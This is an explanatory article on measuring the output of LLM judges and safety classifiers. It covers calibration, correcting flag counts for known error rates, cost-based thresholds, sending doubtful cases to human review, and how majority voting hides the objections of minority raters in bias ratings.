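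This freedom makes it easy to fit noise. Nandakishore found that isotonic regression reduced the ECE on RewardBench to 1.5 points, versus 3.2 with a single temperature fitted to all the benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which has only a few hundred pairs, isotonic regression left an ECE of 12.2 points, twice that of the single temperature. Whatever the method, evaluators need to test the fit on labelled answers they didn't use for fitting. The results for the 100 answers above are too optimistic because the same answers were used for both fitting and testing.

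### Using a fit on a different task

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that a fit generally carries over to new data of the same kind. Afrin and Shihab tested whether fits carry over to a different task, using eight small judges and eight tasks, including maths, summaries and code. They fitted each judge's scores on one task and applied the result to another. Platt scaling made the Brier score worse in 34% of the 448 combinations, and temperature scaling did so in 13%. Fitting a temperature to 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced the share that got worse to 9%. Each combination had only 24 test answers, so these percentages are more reliable than the result for any single combination.

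Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled data from the new task can't guarantee a good fit. Suppose every answer to a new kind of question gets the same score, and the share of bad answers could be either 25% or 75%. The scores would be the same in both cases, so any method that uses only scores must give the same probability in both. That probability will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

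### What remains after the cut-off

When a threshold turns scores into flags, two answers with calibrated scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same fail flag. The first is almost as likely to be good as bad, and the second is almost certainly bad. A person checking failed answers would want to know which is which.

The evaluator can still measure the miss rate among bad outputs and the false-alarm rate among good ones. Both are averages, so they don't show which flags are doubtful.

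The ten calibrated scores from the first section show how this affects a count:

0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.80, 0.90

When scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of bad answers. The scores here add up to 4.0, whereas a threshold of 0.5 flags 2 answers. If the answers are independent, the actual number of bad answers would typically differ from 4.0 by about 1.3.

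The scores also predict the errors that the flags will make. Of the two answers that fail at the 0.5 threshold, 1.7 are expected to be bad, as are 2.3 of the eight that pass. Over many batches like this one, the flags would catch 42.5% of the bad answers and pass 95% of the good ones. The flags count 2 bad answers instead of the expected 4 because they miss many that score just below the threshold.

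### Estimating the true rate from flags

If an evaluator knows the error rates, it is possible to correct the count. The method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, starts from the two ways an output can get flagged. Let s be the share of bad outputs that the judge flags, c the share of good outputs that it passes, and b the base rate. Then

flag rate = s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

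*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* works through the algebra to get the base rate:

b = (flag rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the ten answers, this gives (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.425 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40, or 4 bad answers in 10. The correction recovers the right total from the flags, but it doesn't show which of the eight passing answers are likely to be bad.

Now suppose the store has a better judge, which catches 80% of bad outputs and passes 95% of good ones, and that this judge flags 10% of all outputs. The estimated share of bad outputs is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 67 are bad, and the judge flags 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 good ones, so nearly half of the flags are false alarms.

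The estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the judge passes 93% of good outputs, the same 10% flag rate implies a base rate of 4.1%, and if it passes 97%, the flag rate implies 9.1%. A flag rate of 3% would give a negative base rate, which means that chance or a wrong error rate has distorted the estimate. The formula fails when the judge flags good and bad outputs equally often, because the denominator is then zero.

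### Why the base rate changes what a flag means

The store's judge makes the same kinds of errors whether bad outputs are common or rare, but the meaning of its flags changes. Here are the results for 1,000 outputs:

| | 20% of outputs are bad | 2% of outputs are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs that fail | 160 | 16 |
| Good outputs that fail | 40 | 49 |
| Failing outputs that are really bad | 80% | 25% |
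| Passing outputs that are really bad | 5% | 0.4% |

The third row is what medical statisticians call the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula, s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b)). A team that improves its product lowers b, so most of its flags may now be false alarms even though the judge hasn't changed.

The raw flag rate also understates the improvement. At a base rate of 20%, the judge's 40 misses and 40 false alarms cancel out, so the flag rate is also 20%. At a base rate of 2%, the flag rate is 6.5%. The true rate has fallen by 18 points but the flag rate by only 13.5, because the change in the flag rate equals the change in the true rate multiplied by s + c − 1, here 0.75.

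Calibrated scores have the same weakness. If the share of bad outputs falls from 20% to 2%, but good and bad outputs each get the same scores as before, a score that meant an 80% chance of being bad now means a 25% chance. An evaluator can adjust the scores if only the base rate has changed. Afrin and Shihab tried a method that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores, but it made the Brier score worse in 49% of their combinations, so their tasks evidently differed in other ways too.

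### Correcting flags from real judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to judge models. They estimate the error rates from outputs that both people and the judge have labelled, and calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those rates. In 10,000 simulated evaluations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 labelled ones, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. An interval based on the raw pass rate almost never did, except where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

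The correction can require many labels. In one example, the judge catches 70% of incorrect answers, passes 90% of correct ones, and has a raw pass rate of 30%. Getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points then takes about 200 labelled answers, even with unlimited judged outputs. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the correction reduced the bias for all six models tested, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

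With that many labels available, an evaluator could skip the judge and count the bad outputs among the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that a judge equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected estimate to be able to beat the direct count on precision. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. By the same formula, at a base rate of 6.7%, the corrected estimate from the store's judge would require about 57% more labels than a direct count.

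The correction still works when the base rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where the error rates differed between two models. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers, and it was much worse at assessing Gemma's. The value of s + c − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

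| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw flags | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but it scored well behind on the raw flags, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake worse. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap. This method takes the judge's average over all outputs and adjusts it by the average difference between people's labels and the judge's on a labelled sample. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before relying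 on any correction.

### Uncalibrated scores and flags with known error rates

Some evaluators might object that an uncalibrated score misleads more than a flag with known error rates. Readers will take "0.9" to mean the answer is almost certainly bad, but they will be more careful with a "fail" if they know the false-alarm rate.

The 100 answers in the first table support this objection. At a threshold of 0.5, half of them fail. Of those that fail, 52% are bad, compared with 20% of those that pass. Treating a fail as a 0.52 probability that the answer is bad, and a pass as a 0.20 probability, gives a Brier score of 0.205, which is better than the raw scores' 0.234. But the evaluator needs labelled answers to find those percentages, and can use the same labels to calibrate the scores, which lowers their Brier score to 0.200. The extra gain is small because these scores had only three values.

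Wang and Li (2026) made a similar comparison on real data in *Beyond Hard Labels*. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave probabilities for the categories of news sentences, online comments and protest reports. Wang and Li made hard labels by keeping only the most likely category from each set of probabilities. They used the probabilities and the hard labels separately to estimate relationships such as how much more opinionated left- and right-leaning news outlets are than centrist ones, and compared the results with estimates from human labels.

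Without human correction, the probabilities gave smaller errors than hard labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen on news sentences, the typical error was 16.8 percentage points with probabilities and 12.3 with hard labels, which is consistent with the objection. When both versions were corrected with the same small sample of human labels, the probabilities gave smaller errors in all nine combinations. Qwen's typical error on news sentences was then 9.8 points with probabilities and 12.4 with hard labels.

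This correction works like prediction-powered inference, so the probabilities have to contain information that the hard labels lack, but they don't have to be calibrated. They contained such information for many of the news sentences. Among those that a model labelled "factual", a higher probability generally meant that more of the five human annotators agreed. An unfitted 0.8 is therefore worth storing, though it shouldn't be reported as an 80% chance.

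The benefit of keeping the probabilities depends on the data and the method. With direct correction, it reduced errors by 3% to 21% compared with hard labels, but for online comments, two of the three models still did worse than human labels alone. A second method, which first learns from the human sample how to use the model's output, beat human labels alone in every case, but keeping the probabilities reduced its errors by only 0.6% to 4.1%. For news sentences and protest reports, this was equivalent to needing 6% to 12% fewer human labels when the labelling budget was small. For online comments, the reduction in labels was about 6% with Claude, 1.5% with Qwen and almost nothing with GPT-5.6 Luna.

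## How the threshold is chosen and what depends on it

A calibrated score gives the chance that an answer is bad, but whether to fail the answer also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the store's assistant wrongly promises a refund within five days, a shopper complains and the store may have to compensate her. If the store blocks a good answer, an employee has to write another one. The threshold sets how many mistakes of one kind the store accepts to avoid mistakes of the other.

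### Deriving a threshold from costs

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard method, which is to choose the action with the lower expected loss. Let p be the calibrated probability that an answer is bad.

- Passing the answer is a mistake only if it is bad, so the expected cost is p × cost of a miss.
- Failing it is a mistake only if it is good, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

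Failing is cheaper when (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm is less than p × cost of a miss. Solving for p gives the rule: fail the answer if

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. The threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so the store doesn't need to put a price on a complaint.

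A threshold of 0.2 means failing some answers that are probably fine. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Here are the ten calibrated scores from the earlier sections again:

0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.80, 0.90

The table counts a false alarm as 1 and shows the expected cost for two users, one for whom a miss costs 4 and one for whom it costs 1:

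| Threshold | Answers that fail | Expected false alarms | Expected misses | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 9.50 | 2.60 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.55 | 0.55 | 4.75 | 3.10 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 5.25 | 5.10 |

The user for whom misses are worse than false alarms does best with a threshold of 0.2, and the user for whom both errors are equally bad does best with 0.5. Most of the first user's improvement comes from lowering the threshold to 0.4, because four answers score between 0.4 and 0.5.

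One stored flag per answer can't serve both users well. If the system keeps only the flags from a threshold of 0.5, the user who is harmed more by misses sees eight passes with an average 29% chance of being bad. That is above this user's threshold of 0.2, so the best option with the flags alone is to fail all ten answers, for an expected loss of 6.00 instead of 4.25. If the system keeps only the flags from a threshold of 0.2, the other user sees seven fails with an average 54% chance of being bad. Leaving them all failed gives an expected loss of 3.50 instead of 2.60. If the system kept the scores, each user could apply the right threshold.

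The simple formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If staff must rewrite every failed answer, good or bad, at a cost of 1, the store pays 1 for a fail and an expected 4p for a pass, so the threshold rises to 0.25. Elkan's general formula covers such cases by subtracting the cost of the right decision on an output from the cost of the wrong one.

The rule also works for grades once people have checked a sample. In the store's sample, 15% of the answers graded 4 contained an unsupported claim. Those answers should pass if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, but fail if it is nine times as bad, because the threshold is then 0.1.

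### Default thresholds

Many tools come with a default threshold, such as Microsoft's pass mark of 3 out of 5. A default of 0.5 is right if the scores are calibrated and passing a bad answer is as serious a mistake as failing a good one. A pass mark of 3 can't be interpreted this way until someone measures how often answers with each grade are bad.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that the usual threshold of 0.5 was a poor choice for two of the three models it examined. It measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so testing them at 0.5 would underrate them. The third model, Gemma 3 27B, had no special training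 for the task. It flagged too much, and changing its threshold made very little difference.

A default threshold sometimes works because it happens to be close to the value that tuning would give. *FanarGuard* (2025), which presents a set of moderation filters for Arabic, chose the threshold for each filter that gave the best F1 on the training data. On a 1-to-5 scale, these thresholds were 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3. Using the midpoint, 3.0, for every filter caused only a small drop in performance on public benchmarks, but the midpoint was known to be close to the tuned values only because the tuning had been done.

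### Tuning on labelled examples

Another common method is to try many thresholds on a labelled validation set and keep the one with the best accuracy or F1. Accuracy counts wrong passes and wrong fails equally, and it depends on the base rate. If 2% of outputs are bad, passing everything is 98% accurate, so the most accurate threshold may be one that never fails anything.

F1 does not include good outputs that pass, so it depends on the base rate in a different way. Failing every output gives an F1 of 0.96 if 93% of outputs are bad, but only 0.05 if 2.5% are.

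Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested how well thresholds for detecting hallucinations carry over between kinds of question. Four small models answered 50 questions from each of three sets, and Cherif chose thresholds for six detection methods by finding the best F1 on one set. The table shows the average F1 when the same thresholds were applied to each set, with the share of hallucinated answers in brackets:

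| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense (2.5%) | Open-domain (74%) | Scientific (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Thresholds chosen on the two sets with many hallucinations were nearly useless on the commonsense questions. Cherif sensibly concludes that each domain needs its own threshold, but the high F1 scores in the table are weak evidence that the detectors work. Failing every answer would have scored about 0.85 on the open-domain set and 0.96 on the scientific one, as well as or better than the detectors. The commonsense scores are based on only five hallucinations, and even thresholds chosen on that set did badly there. The experiment therefore shows more about how strongly F1 depends on the base rate than about whether a good detector's threshold would carry over to another domain.

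If only the base rate has changed, an evaluator can calculate the new threshold without tuning again. Elkan proves a formula for this, which is simplest in odds. The new threshold's odds are the old threshold's odds times the old base-rate odds, divided by the new base-rate odds. Suppose the store calibrated its scores when 20% of answers were bad, and now only 2% are. An old threshold of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.25 to 0.0204, so the new threshold has odds of 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.0204, or about 3.06, which is a score of about 0.75.

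### Fixing the false-alarm rate

Safety teams often choose a threshold by starting from how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark report for a security product, limits false alarms to 1% of acceptable inputs because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector above roughly that rate. The evaluation of *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a model that reviews conversations for harmful content, uses limits of 5% and 10%, with separate thresholds for users' requests and models' responses.

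This method is easy to maintain because setting the threshold requires only examples of acceptable outputs, which are usually plentiful. But a false-alarm limit does not reflect the base rate or how bad a miss is. When the limit for *Iris Content Guard* rose from 5% to 10% of safe requests, the share of harmful requests it caught rose from 78.6% to 88.6%. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, the looser limit catches 2 more of them and causes 49 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If 200 are harmful, it catches 20 more and causes 40 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

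The limit on false alarms also stops holding when acceptable inputs change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set safety detectors' thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate on curated prompts. On real users' messages, the rate was higher in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, and it was 12% to 27% for one detector.

A team can check for this problem before release. *Gate AI* applies one threshold to all its datasets, then calculates the threshold each dataset would need to meet the 1% limit on its own. If those thresholds differ widely, the shared one is wrong for some data sources.

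### Borrowing a pass mark

When a pass mark comes from outside, the people running the test can't move it to flatter a model. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write solutions to German law exam cases and used the pass mark of the state examination. Candidates need at least 4 of 18 grade points, which corresponds to 50 out of 100 on the marking scheme the judge models followed.

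A borrowed mark assumes that the judge grades like the examiners who normally use it. Six judges scored the same set of solutions, with very different results:

| Judge | Pass rate | Pass rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88% | 58% |

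The last column corrects for each judge's average difference from human graders. This brings five of the judges within nine points of one another but moves Gemini from second most lenient to strictest. The corrections are rough because people had graded only 15 of the model-written solutions.

The judges' rankings of the 12 systems agreed much more closely, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97 for GPT-5.4-mini and each of the other judges. A stricter or more lenient judge moves every system's scores in the same direction, which hardly affects the order but moves many solutions across the pass mark. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 49.3 points with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and 65.1 with Qwen. If the store switched judges but kept the same threshold, the assistant's pass rate could jump even though the assistant hadn't changed.

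How closely a model grader agrees with human graders can also depend on who wrote the text. Gemini scored human-written solutions, some of them written with AI help, about 7 points higher than human graders did, and model-written solutions 18 points higher. A correction measured on the first group would have been much too small for the second. GPT-5.4-mini's average scores were almost the same as the human graders' on both groups, but its pass/fail agreement with them (Cohen's kappa) was 0.60 on the 30 human-written solutions and 0.40 on the 15 model-written ones.

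Even human examiners can give the same exam very different grades. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on the 18-point scale, a wider gap than the failing range of 0 to 3.

### Curves that cover every threshold

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting results for all of them. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of bad outputs that fail against the share of good outputs that fail, with one point for each threshold. The 100 answers used to explain calibration, of which 36 were bad, give these points:

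| Threshold | Bad answers that fail | Good answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.70, on a scale where random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

The curve shows which trade-offs are available, but choosing between them still requires the costs and the base rate. If both mistakes cost 1, the 100 answers cost 30 at a threshold of 0.9 and 34 at 0.5. If a miss costs 4, they cost 84 at 0.9 and 64 at 0.5. (Failing everything also costs 64, which suggests that this judge isn't much help to a user with such costly misses.)

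AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how well a particular threshold works. The method with the second-highest AUROC in Cherif's experiment, 0.638, compared several answers to the same question and gave a higher score when they disagreed. Most of its scores fell between 0.1 and 0.3, and even among the answers it scored between 0.05 and 0.20, 39% to 69% were hallucinated. At the default threshold of 0.5, the method would have passed most of the hallucinations.

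A single area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that fail half of all good outputs. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting how much a detector catches at a stated low false-alarm rate, with AUROC as a supplement. The evaluation of *Iris Content Guard* reports a compromise, the partial area for false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%, rescaled so that 1 is perfect. The result is 0.728 for requests and 0.879 for responses.

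All of these curves require scores. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of safety filters, left out measures that cover all thresholds because many commercial services, including Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail, return a flag without a score. Customers of such a service can measure its misses and false alarms at the vendor's threshold, but can't find out whether another threshold would suit them better.

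### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A system doesn't have to pass or fail every output. It can also send some to a person, an option that Chow analysed in 1970 under the name of rejection. Suppose a review costs half as much as a false alarm, a miss still costs four times as much, and the reviewer is always right. The store then has three choices for each answer:

- Pass it, at an expected cost of 4p.
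- Fail it, at an expected cost of 1 − p.
- Review it, at a cost of 0.5.

The two thresholds are 0.125 and 0.5, because review has a lower expected loss than passing when p is above 0.125 and a lower expected loss than failing when p is below 0.5. Three of the ten answers (0.05, 0.10 and 0.10) pass, two (0.80 and 0.90) fail, and the five between 0.30 and 0.45 go to a person. The expected loss is 1.00 for the passes, 0.30 for the fails and 2.50 for the reviews. The total is 3.80, compared with 4.25 for the best single threshold.

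As the cost of a review rises, the band between the thresholds narrows. It closes at a cost of 0.8, where both thresholds equal 0.2, the threshold for a system with no reviewer.

When a miss and a false alarm each carry a penalty of 1 and a review carries a penalty of c, with c below 0.5, an output should go to review if its probability is in the symmetrical band between c and 1 − c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state this rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* and prove that two ordinary pass/fail decisions, with thresholds of c and 1 − c, are enough to apply it. An output goes to review when the two decisions differ. A system that can store only flags could therefore keep two per output and still mark the doubtful cases.

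Reviewers make mistakes, which can shrink the band considerably. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) gives formulas that allow a review to cost more for bad outputs than for good ones. Suppose the store's reviewer wrongly passes one bad answer in ten. Reviewing a bad answer then costs 0.5 plus a tenth of 4, or 0.9. The two thresholds become 0.14 and 0.36, so only the answer at 0.30 is worth reviewing. The four between 0.40 and 0.45 should fail, because a review that might miss the problem costs more than rewriting the answer.

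A wide band can look better than it is because it removes the hardest cases from the error count. Grandvalet and colleagues used medical data to compare rules for setting the band, counting each review as 0.45 of an error. On a liver disease dataset, one rule sent 34.5% of cases to review and made errors on 15.4%. Their own rule sent 7.9% to review and made errors on 25.2%. With reviews included, the totals were 30.9 and 28.8 per 100 cases, a difference well within the noise.

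### A separate cost for each output

So far we have treated every miss as equally serious, but a wrong refund deadline matters more on a £2,000 sofa than on a £5 mug. Elkan gives an example from card payments in which some of the costs depend on the size of the payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

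Most judgements about text have no price attached. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose estimating the cost of an error from how clear-cut the case is, and they give three ways to do it:

- With several raters, use the size of ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)). A 10–0 vote gives 2.40 and a 6–4 vote gives 0.34, so an error on the unanimous case counts about seven times as much.
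- With a measurement and a cut-off, use the distance between them.
- With one rater's grade, use its distance from the middle of the scale.

Their measure, normalised excess cost, is the total cost of the items a classifier gets wrong divided by the total cost of all items. If every item costs the same, it equals the ordinary error rate. They tried it on four real datasets:

| Task | Source of the costs | Error rate | Normalised excess cost |
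|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic online comments | Raters' votes | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys in barn photos | Raters' votes | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| High blood pressure | Distance from 130 mmHg | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7-point rating | 11.7% | 10.4% |

On the comments, the cost-weighted figure is a third of the error rate, so most of the classifier's mistakes were on comments that had divided the raters. The figure depends on how votes are converted into weights, and another formula reduced it to 0.9%. The measure rarely changes which classifier looks best, since its rank correlation with the error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98. It is more useful for showing what kind of mistakes a classifier makes. Calculating it requires the original votes, measurements or grades, which are missing if only the flag is stored.

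Using the costs to improve classifiers mostly didn't work. Kang and Mussmann gave costly examples more weight in training, showed them more often, and set thresholds by Elkan's method, but none of these methods consistently beat ordinary training on the real datasets. Elkan's method lowered the cost from 4.2% to 3.7% for the turkeys and raised it from 14.8% to 15.3% for blood pressure. Cost-weighted training did help on artificial data where a classifier could predict each item's cost from its features. The weak performance on real data doesn't count against deriving a threshold from known costs, as the bank does, because the bank knows the size of a payment before it decides.

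The larger difficulty is that a case can be important without being clear. In the hospital summary described earlier, raters would be unsure whether the penicillin allergy was an error, and if they split evenly, the formula would assign zero cost to misjudging it, even though that mistake could kill the patient. Kang and Mussmann accept that real costs, such as harm to users or legal liability, should replace or supplement the estimates where they exist. They also warn that raters may disagree about a comment because few of them belong to the group it concerns, in which case the formula would assign a low cost to errors affecting that group. They recommend checking whether low-cost items are concentrated in particular groups before using the costs.

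## Bias ratings and the disagreement that a majority vote removes

When evaluators use raters' votes to estimate how serious an error is, a split vote makes the case look unimportant. In bias ratings, a split vote can also mean that an output offends some people and not others. Suppose a shopper asks a store's assistant for presents for her niece and nephew, and mentions that one loves cooking and the other loves insects, without saying which is which. The assistant suggests a toy kitchen for the niece and a microscope for the nephew. Three of five raters judge the reply biased and two don't, so the system stores a fail.

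### Why raters disagree

The 3–2 vote could have several causes. One rater may have clicked the wrong button. The guidelines may ask about "unfair treatment" without saying whether a stereotype counts, so raters make up their own rules. The text may be ambiguous, since the shopper didn't say which child loves cooking and the raters can't tell whether the assistant guessed from the children's sex. Or all five raters may understand the reply and the rules the same way but disagree about whether the suggestion is unfair.

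If raters disagree because one of them slipped, asking again corrects it. Better guidelines fix disagreement caused by unclear instructions, and showing raters more of the conversation may fix disagreement caused by missing context. None of these resolves a difference in values, because nobody has made a mistake. You can't tell the cause from the votes alone. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn of circular reasoning in which people call a task subjective because raters disagree about it, then accept the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective.

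### One true answer or several

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, combine these causes in a statistical model. The traditional approach assumes that each item j has one true value, μj. Their model also gives each rater i a personal reading of the item:

μij = μj + δij

Here μj is the value the population shares, and δij is the stable difference between that value and rater i's own reading. Three more terms cover the ways a rating can differ from what the rater really thinks: the difficulty of the item (βj); the rater's habits across all items (ρi), such as overlooking sarcasm; and temporary lapses from tiredness or distraction on occasion t (σijt).

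Suppose the reply about presents has a shared value of 2 on a bias scale from 0 to 4, and two raters have personal differences of +1 and −1 from it. Without lapses, they would rate it 3 and 1. If the first rater gives it a 4 on Monday and a 3 on Tuesday, Monday's extra point is a lapse. Averaging several ratings from the same person removes lapses but keeps the personal difference. Averaging over many people removes the personal differences too and leaves 2, which is the right answer if those differences were mistakes but a view that neither rater holds if they were opinions.

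It is reasonable to assume that each item has one correct label when disagreement comes mainly from difficult items and the raters are otherwise interchangeable, as when they judge whether a reply mentions a price. To test this assumption, Chew and colleagues look at how often raters accept one another's labels. If a few items are difficult for everyone, a single correct label is plausible. If some raters consistently differ from the rest, or certain pairs consistently agree with each other, the raters probably have different interpretations.

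They applied the test to VariErr, a dataset in which four raters decided whether one statement follows from another. The raters labelled 500 pairs of statements and explained their choices. Two months later, the raters judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and accepted about 90%. The variance in acceptance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, 0.23 between particular pairs of raters, and 0.02 between the people who wrote the labels.

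Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single one. Those variances give the conclusion only mixed support, because items accounted for about four times as much variance as pairs, and the differences between judges may only mean that some were stricter. Their results on ambiguous items are more persuasive. These items had nine times the odds of getting a label that differed from the consensus, but raters tended to stand by their own labels on them, with lower odds of rejecting them later (an odds ratio of 0.68). Still, four raters are too few to support broad conclusions about people in general.

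### The arithmetic of a majority vote

A majority vote flags an output when more than half the raters object, so it distorts votes in the same way that other cut-offs distort scores. Votes of 5–0 and 3–2 get the same flag, while votes of 3–2 and 2–3 get opposite flags even though they differ by only one rater's vote.

The flag also depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 40% of a population finds an output biased, a random panel of five flags it when three, four or five members object:

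10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

The panel flags the output about 32% of the time, and two separate panels would give it opposite flags 43% of the time. Larger panels are more consistent:

| Share of people who find the output biased | Panel of 5 flags it | Panel of 25 flags it | Panel of 101 flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
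| 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

Adding raters makes a majority-vote flag more repeatable, but it also hides a minority's objections more often. If 40% of people find each of 100 replies biased, the average person would object to 40 of them. By majority vote, panels of five would flag about 32, and panels of 101 would flag about 2.

The loss is worse when the objections come mostly from one group. Suppose a reply offends 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of the store's customers, and 10% of everyone else, or 24% of customers overall. A random panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would flag the reply only 9% of the time, while a panel of five from the group would flag it 94% of the time. About a third of random panels would include nobody from the group.

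Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority labels can also contradict one another. If different panels rate two sentences containing the same phrase, and most of one panel finds the phrase offensive while most of the other doesn't, the sentences get opposite labels even if every rater is consistent. A classifier trained on these labels has to treat the contradiction as noise.

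### Who disagrees with whom

Research since at least 2021 has shown that disagreement about offensive language is related to people's beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five contained swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The raters also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

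The strongest predictor of how people rated the anti-Black posts was their score on a scale of racist beliefs. People with higher scores rated the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variance. People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53), and conservatives rated them as less racist (−0.44). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 on a 5-point scale of offensiveness and white raters 3.59. A company that balances its panel by race alone could therefore still get one that leans heavily toward one set of attitudes.

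The pattern was different for the other posts. Raters with traditional values found swearing more offensive (correlation 0.25). Raters with higher racism scores were slightly more likely to rate the posts in African American English as racist (0.09), but Black and white raters didn't differ in how offensive they found these posts.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rating each post. The results for anti-Black posts were in the same direction as the first study's. Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in them. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues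 describe this part of the work as a pilot.

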